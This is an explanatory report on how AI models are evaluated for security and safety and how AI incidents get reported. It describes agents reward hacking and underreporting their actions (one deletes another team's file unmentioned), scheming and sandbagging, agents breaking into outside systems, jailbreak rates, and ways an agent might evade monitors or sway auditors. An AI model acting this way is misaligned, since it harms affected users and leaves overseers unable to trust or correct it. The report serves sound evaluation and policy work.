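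A security evaluation measures what a capable opponent could do with a model, or to it. Evaluators begin with a threat model, such as a small group with some training in biology that wants to make a pathogen. They then try to get the best possible performance out of the AI model, which they call elicitation. They may remove its safeguards, train it further, give it better tools and let it attempt a task many times, because a determined attacker would do the same. To measure how much the model helps, they can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine. If 25% of the first group and 10% of the second complete a practice task, the "uplift" is 15 percentage points. Red-teamers meanwhile look for ways around the safeguards.

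Some evaluations have to be secret. A good test of knowledge about nuclear weapon design would help someone trying to build a weapon, so since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear risks. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not release it. Secrecy keeps the questions from attackers, but it also stops outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

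A safety evaluation measures how often a system causes harm in ordinary use and identifies how that harm comes about. Evaluators begin with the intended use, such as summarising patients' notes for hospital doctors. They search for hazards, estimate how often each would occur and set out the results in a safety case. Their tests should resemble real work, including badly scanned notes and tired doctors. Removing the safeguards would distort the results, because the hospital will use the model with them on.

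The leading AI companies' frameworks are closer to the security design. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, starts by identifying capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without further precautions. Many safety engineers consider this only a test of a component. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that good benchmark scores and red-teaming results are necessary but cannot establish that a system is safe, because safety also depends on the people and procedures around the model. Its example is Boeing, which argued that a control system's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots.

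### What a clean record proves

Suppose evaluators run a model 3,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. A rate of 0.1% may be good enough for a tool that drafts letters, but a model that does a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean runs.

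They would also need independent runs that resemble real use. If they ran each of 30 prompts 100 times and the model nearly always handled a given prompt the same way, they would learn little more than they would from 30 runs, and the limit would be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

An attacker can overcome even a very reliable safeguard by persistence. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is

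1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a model fails on about one request in a million, a million honest users who each make one request can expect about one failure, which will probably spoil something harmless. An attacker who makes a million attempts can expect about one failure too, but chooses the request and needs only one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Attackers who learn from failed attempts will succeed sooner, while a safeguard that blocks a whole type of attack may stop a million variations of it.

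One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it provides almost no evidence of how often ordinary users will see that failure. For example, a red-teamer may work for weeks to find a strange 400-word prompt that makes a medical assistant recommend a lethal dose. If no doctor would ever type that prompt, the hospital still needs to measure how often the assistant fails on ordinary notes.

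### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system or oversteps a limit instead of doing its task properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

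The cheating rate is a safety measurement, since the agents were doing ordinary tasks and nobody was attacking them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan also measures security, for example the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The last column below is calculated from that chance and shows what a persistent attacker could expect if the attempts were independent.

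| Model | Cheats on an ordinary task | One attempt breaks the chemical safeguards | At least one break in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 95% |

A business choosing an agent for office work could reasonably be pleased with Astra's 0.8%, but a security analyst would notice that someone who spends an afternoon trying has an even chance of breaking its chemical safeguards. Models can also rank differently on different types of test. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material they read.

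An average attack success rate can hide large differences between attackers. Gray Swan reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 volunteer red-teamers, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 of the volunteers broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early, but a safeguard that stops most amateurs can evidently still fail often against skilled attackers.

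The cheating rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, about what one would expect from 140 independent runs. That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, but small differences near the top of the ranking may be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

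How often a model cheats on a test depends heavily on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. With the most permissive set, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions and threats of failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. NIST, the American standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from one set of hacking tasks. It warned that its figures reflected what its review tool had detected and were not absolute claims about any model.

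Britain's AI Security Institute is similarly careful in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It describes using an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. All five models in the institute's hacking tests cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking a model how it behaved therefore can't replace reading the record of what it did.

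Cheating also complicates security evaluations. A model that looks up the answers will seem better at hacking than it is, but one that breaks into the scoring software has shown real skill. Security evaluators therefore have to distinguish the two kinds of cheating, though safety evaluators can count both as failures.

### A hazard analysis of an AI company

Evaluators can only measure the rate of a failure they have thought of. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find failures they would otherwise miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, to an AI company that uses an agent to write code and run experiments. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, which might try to send secret code to someone outside the company.

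Mylius listed six losses the company would want to avoid and focused on the theft of its intellectual property. The next step was a diagram of who or what controls the agent, including the developers, a weaker AI model that monitors it, a human auditor and the software that passes work between them. Mylius then examined each command as in the analysis of the cockpit door. Four of the results were:

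| Command | How it could go wrong | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut the agent down | They wait too long after an attempted theft | Research managers want to finish urgent work, and security staff can't overrule them |
| Software clears the agent's memory between tasks | Some of the memory survives | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory has gone |
| Software sends suspicious work to a human auditor | The auditor approves harmful code | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
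| The agent asks for access to files | It hides notes to itself in them | The filter misses a pattern of small, frequent changes |

The delayed shutdown is the most instructive case because it shows a failure that no amount of red-teaming the model would reveal. The monitor works and the developers see the attempted theft, but the company still loses its code because it has given the wrong people the final say over the shutdown.

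Mylius found causes of harm that were missing from an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same situation. This is limited evidence for the method, because the sketch was not meant to be complete and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis also does not estimate how likely each cause is. On the effort required, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found.

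The study also shows that the two kinds of evaluation can work together. Its list of hazards came from a threat model in which the agent might be a spy, and its search for causes came from safety engineering.

### A safety case under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

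1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their team of six spent about a day a week on this for three months.

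They had trouble working out what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use.

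The reviewers challenged the first premise with two examples of great damage done without any stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is better. If ordinary checks can miss an honest mistake of that size, they could also miss sabotage that looks like one, and the saboteur would not need exceptional stealth. But a scheming model would still have to know which change would do the damage, so the example is weaker evidence against the claim about situational awareness.

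For the second premise, the reviewers found moderate evidence that the model did not show the two abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had examined only the model, whereas regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also examine how the company works.

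Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard needed for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. They showed that a small team of outsiders can find serious gaps in a published argument. They had little contact with the company and ran no tests of their own, so they did not show that the model was dangerous. The review took about four person-months, which is very little by the standards of aircraft certification but may seem long to a company about to release a model.

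### Can tests show that something is absent?

Sandbagging is part of a more general objection. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests that only observe what a model does cannot verify some claims. They accept that such tests can show that a model has an ability or measure how biased its answers are. But a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as one without that goal.

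A calculation shows how much depends on whether the model ever slips. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with one would reveal it in one run out of every 1,000. Such a model would get through 3,000 runs without a slip only 5% of the time, while an innocent model always would. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of a hidden goal is therefore

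(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

But if the model always recognises a test and never slips during one, its record will be clean whether or not it has a hidden goal. Even after a billion clean runs, the evaluators should still put the chance of a hidden goal at 10%. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so evaluators can't assume that the slip rate in tests matches the rate in real use. Current models often cheat in tests, which suggests that they are far from perfect at hiding misbehaviour, though a model that hid it perfectly would not appear in those figures.

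One reply is that aircraft makers also rely on tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics limits what an aircraft can do, and that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models fail. An aircraft also can't recognise a test flight and behave better during it.

Another reply is that evaluators need better access to models. Seth and Sankarapu agree, but say that more access will help only if evaluators use it to examine what happens inside the model. They propose adding evidence from linear probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, then out of a million answers the probes would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. They would help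 investigators decide which answers to examine, but would not settle whether a particular answer was deceptive.

Critics could also say that the proposal replaces one kind of weak evidence with another, since a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection. They therefore want evaluators to combine probes with disabling the relevant parts of the model and comparing the model before and after safety training. They propose a voluntary trial, and say that if it fails, governments should stop asking developers to prove such things.

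AI control instead aims for safeguards that hold even against a scheming model. If they do, nobody needs to know whether the model has a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself. Their objection may be a better argument for changing the laws than for rejecting control. Engineers design a reactor's containment to hold after a meltdown without having to prove that a meltdown can't happen, and they can test the containment directly.

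### The institutes before and after their new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Much of the institutes' early testing was security evaluation, despite the word "safety" in their names. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, measuring the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to break Claude's safeguards. The British institute studied AI's effects on society as well.

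When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. It also announced a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The work changed, but the institute kept studying unintended behaviour. It went on to measure cheating, and its researchers published a case study on evaluating alignment in April 2026. In August, one of its evaluations revealed unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

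The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. That September it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Assessing a rival's products was new. But CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also studied how agents cheat in tests, which is a matter of reliability as much as security.

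Seth and Sankarapu see both renamings as part of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before release. The British record does not support this, because the institute has done more work on misaligned behaviour under its new name than under its old one. Their view fits the United States a little better, because the government there openly changed the institute's priorities, though hacking and biology remained among them. The government later changed the centre's initials again, to CAISSI, but that does not show that its tests changed.

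According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June draft of a bill in Congress would give the American centre, CAISI, a firmer basis by establishing it in law. Its director would oversee evaluations of both American systems and those of competitors.

### Who should examine models, and when?

Brundage (2026) points out that outsiders have no reliable way to check AI developers' claims about safety and security. The developers themselves have called for federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists alignment risks alongside hacking and biological misuse as threats to national security, so it treats the risk of an accident as a security matter. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results.

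Lawmakers have chosen several ways to organise the examination. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and the other three entries in the table are proposals in Congress.

| Law or proposal | Main form of examination | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits of large developers | Every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits by private verifiers | While the developer operates |
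| MONITOR Act | Government approval of advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | During development |

Requiring approval before release makes sense for anyone worried about open weights, because nobody can recall a model after publication. It also resembles aircraft certification. But the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a regulator who waited for a release application would have acted too late. Approval also depends most heavily on tests of the finished model, so it depends on whether the model behaves normally while being tested.

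Annual audits are much better suited to examining how a company works than to judging a particular model, which the company may release and replace between audits. An auditor could ask, for example, who has the authority to shut down an agent and whether anyone has ever overruled that person. Weaknesses in this chain of authority can last for years, so a yearly visit may be enough to find them.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, prefer private auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a plan in which CAISI would license the auditors, and developers would face penalties of $1 million per violation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that auditors should compete.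 NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objects that the audits could expose trade secrets. Another risk is that developers may prefer the most lenient of the competing auditors, and licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke licences.

An audit can also miss a risk because the law defines safety incidents too narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" left out cases in which a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls. The laws of California and New York include these cases. An auditor who followed the federal draft could leave out the behaviour that is hardest to detect with ordinary tests.

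The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Evaluators who were there every day could examine models before release and see whether staff followed the rules when rushed. This arrangement could also improve security, because evaluators who work on site do not need a copy of the model's weights. But each evaluator is another person who could leak secrets, and those who spend years in one company may come to see its risks as its managers do. Moving evaluators between companies would make that less likely, but each evaluator could then leak several companies' secrets.

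## Who should be told about an AI incident?

Evaluators who worked inside AI companies would see some accidents as they happened. For now, outsiders mostly must wait for the companies to tell them. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

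OpenAI apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But a company that wants to do better will get conflicting advice. Safety engineers want news of an accident to reach everyone who might have a similar one, while security specialists first ask who could exploit the news.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

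The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish them. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

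The protection for people who report has limits. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. This applies only if the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years, and it does not cover crimes or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aviation accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't make rules or punish anyone. The airline and the manufacturer help investigate because they know the aircraft best, but their lawyers and insurers can't take part. Victims can use the investigators' factual findings in court, but the law bars them from using the board's conclusions about the cause.

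Near misses also show more quickly than accidents whether a remedy works. Suppose AI agents escape their limits 100 times a year, and one escape in 100 does serious harm. If better safeguards halve the number of escapes, a regulator who hears about all of them will see about 50 instead of 100, a drop too large to be chance. A regulator who hears only about serious harm has a 37% chance of hearing about no cases in a year under the old safeguards and a 61% chance under the better ones. One year without a reported case is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards have improved.

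### How security specialists share bad news

A report about a software flaw can teach people how to exploit it. Computer security specialists deal with this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, and the details stay secret until users can install a fix. Because some makers used to ignore such reports for years, many finders now set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users have time to update.

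Companies also use closed groups to warn each other about attacks. American banks, power companies and other industries have run such groups, called information sharing and analysis centres, since the late 1990s. Members often label their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients must not share a red warning, but they can share an amber one with others in their organisations who need it, a green one with the wider professional community, and a clear one with anyone.

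The AI industry has the beginnings of such a centre. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to get into or manipulate their models, and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies were putting the agreement into practice.

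Security investigators also try to find out who is responsible, so that police can make an arrest or a government can retaliate. The NTSB leaves blame to others because witnesses who fear punishment say less. After a break-in by an AI agent, though, even investigators who only want to prevent a repeat need to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its servers days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, KQED reported. Until then, Hugging Face did not know whom to contact, and the people who could examine the agents' training were unaware of a problem.

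### An attempt at both

In 2021, after Russian spies used a SolarWinds software update to break into the networks of several American government agencies, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. It was meant to do for cyberattacks what the NTSB does for crashes. Officials and private experts would study a major attack together and publish what others should learn from it.

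The board published reviews of a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior American officials. In the last and bluntest review, published in 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. A confidential warning would have put much less pressure on the company to change.

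The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and its members had other jobs, some of them at companies that competed with those under review. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although President Biden had directed it to start there in the executive order that created it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks at the time. Because the board rested on an executive order, a new administration could dismiss all its members at once, whereas Congress had created the National Transportation Safety Board by law and given its members fixed terms.

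### What the rules require

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report that a model has broken out of its limits. States and the European Union have their own rules, and the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act | October 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
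| Trigger | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights | Control incidents and near misses |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | None in law |
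| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or police or a similar authority in the 24-hour cases | A new state office, DIGIT | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Near misses | Not required, apart from some deception | Not required, apart from some deception | Not required | Included |
| Protection | Reports exempt from public records requests; some staff protected as whistleblowers | General state whistleblower law | Confidentiality for trade secrets; EU whistleblower law | Guidance can't grant legal protection |
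| Publication | Yearly anonymous summary by the state from 2027 | Yearly report by the state office | Not routine | Recommended |

Illinois will use the same 72-hour deadline as New York. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

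The deadlines differ partly because lawmakers have not settled what the reports are for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that a report's purpose should determine its deadline and contents. An official trying to stop an attack needs a few facts within hours, whereas an investigator looking for causes can wait weeks for a full account. California's ordinary 15-day limit is too long for the official and may be too short for the investigator. An early report followed by a fuller one would work better. The NTSB similarly publishes preliminary facts after about a month and a final report a year or two later.

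SB 53's reporting deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip in July, and the company noticed in late September. If the tip had been reportable, a report in early October would have been on time. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore leave an incident unreported for months and still comply with the rule.

More rules could also add duplication. Healey cites the federal government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 agencies with such requirements, only three accept another agency's form. A 2022 law was supposed to bring reports from critical infrastructure to CISA, but the rule needed to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

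### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

At a hearing on 10 August, Mission Local reported, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident", most of which appears in a California State Assembly analysis, explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

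1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

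The break-in injured nobody, so the first and third do not apply. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The break-in fell far short of both thresholds. The fourth kind fits best, because OpenAI's agents did get around its controls. But one would still have to argue that they had deceived the company and that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

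This definition suits neither tradition. Safety engineers want to hear about failures before anyone gets hurt, but the law mostly covers failures that have already injured someone. Security specialists would want to know at once if spies stole the weights of the best American model, but the first item leaves out any theft that has not yet hurt someone.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report several kinds of incident, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener thinks the governor should have accepted the earlier version, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That version would have been easier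 to apply to the break-in, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had risen.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the visa applications or the false tip, which didn't bypass anyone's security. It also would not clearly cover the warning that could have prevented the break-in, which came in May when an OpenAI team saw that agents had got past OpenAI's own controls but not yet anyone else's.

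OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, although it isn't clear that it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. A wider duty to report would not have solved that problem, because the AI Office objected to what OpenAI disclosed.

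### Washington chooses a recipient

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that the task force used its first formal meeting to choose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to design the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

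Telling a defence official makes sense for security reasons. A break-in that looks like the work of a runaway agent may be the work of a foreign state, and the Pentagon can handle secret intelligence about it. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers alert a government agency within 24 hours so that it can coordinate an emergency response.

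The Pentagon is a less promising choice for learning from mistakes. Pilots began to trust the aviation reporting scheme after their reports went to an agency with no power over them. The Pentagon buys AI models and has its own plans for using them, so a developer may hesitate to tell it about an embarrassing near miss. Its strong habits of secrecy could also keep safety lessons from the companies that need them. In Japan, the companies running nuclear plants never received safety advice that American regulators had issued as a confidential security measure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers as an important part of the design. Michael could divide the work, with urgent alerts going to the Pentagon and near misses to a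 civilian agency such as NIST.

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, practise their response, and set up a channel through which victims can reach them. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

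The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company under the guidance, but the press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the press release might leave out internal failures that it should examine under the guidance.

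The United States has also proposed a system for it and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Older nuclear agreements could serve as models. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1986 Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and states then negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An alert is meant to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it needs to contain very little. A government could say that its agent is in the other's network, that nobody sent it, and how to block it, without giving away many secrets.

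A government may not believe another state's alert about a runaway agent, because a state caught spying would have every reason to blame one and the claim would be hard to check. An alert would be more credible if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and included a way to stop the agent. Someone also has to answer the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

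### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
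5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of this would be familiar to an air accident investigator. For example, the data that developers must keep would serve as a flight recorder. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's voluntary agreement. GovAI says such investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. An investigator with legal powers could pursue those questions without the company's consent. CSET had earlier proposed an independent agency to investigate incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

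The fourth recommendation comes from the security tradition, but it would work better for accidents than for attacks. If agents carried an identifier that websites could read, Hugging Face might have known within minutes whose agents were involved. But a criminal would remove the identifier, and an agent trying to avoid detection might too, although the agents in Anthropic's four break-ins did not try to hide.

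The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in bad policies, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. California lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Carnegie accepts that the state still needs to make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. This is a large concession, because a law meant to generate evidence did not require a report of the most important AI incident of its first year. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic and the California office that receives the reports, so they will see how well the system works from both sides.

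Fischer and Presta put more weight on the gap in the law. They note that no breakout has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. The main American hacking law, they add, requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to apply when an agent acted by itself. Companies are therefore largely free to decide what to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of some incidents, but the delays over Medicare and Gemini show that voluntary disclosure can be uneven.

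Even GovAI's broader rules would miss some incidents with open-weight models, because the developers often don't hear about them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want the companies that adapt and deploy models to report incidents too. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents.

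### What a candid report gives away

The details that make an incident report useful also make it sensitive. Consider what a full account of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might contain:

| Detail | Who could use it to prevent a repeat | Who else might want it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw in widely used software | The software's maker | Attackers | After users have had time to install a repair |
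| How the agents avoided the monitors | Other developers and evaluators | Attackers, and perhaps future models trained on the report | After developers have improved the monitors |
| What an unreleased model can do | Government evaluators | Rival companies and states | When the model comes out, or later |
| Managers restarted a test without hearing about an earlier warning | Every developer | Litigants and regulators | As soon as investigators confirm it |

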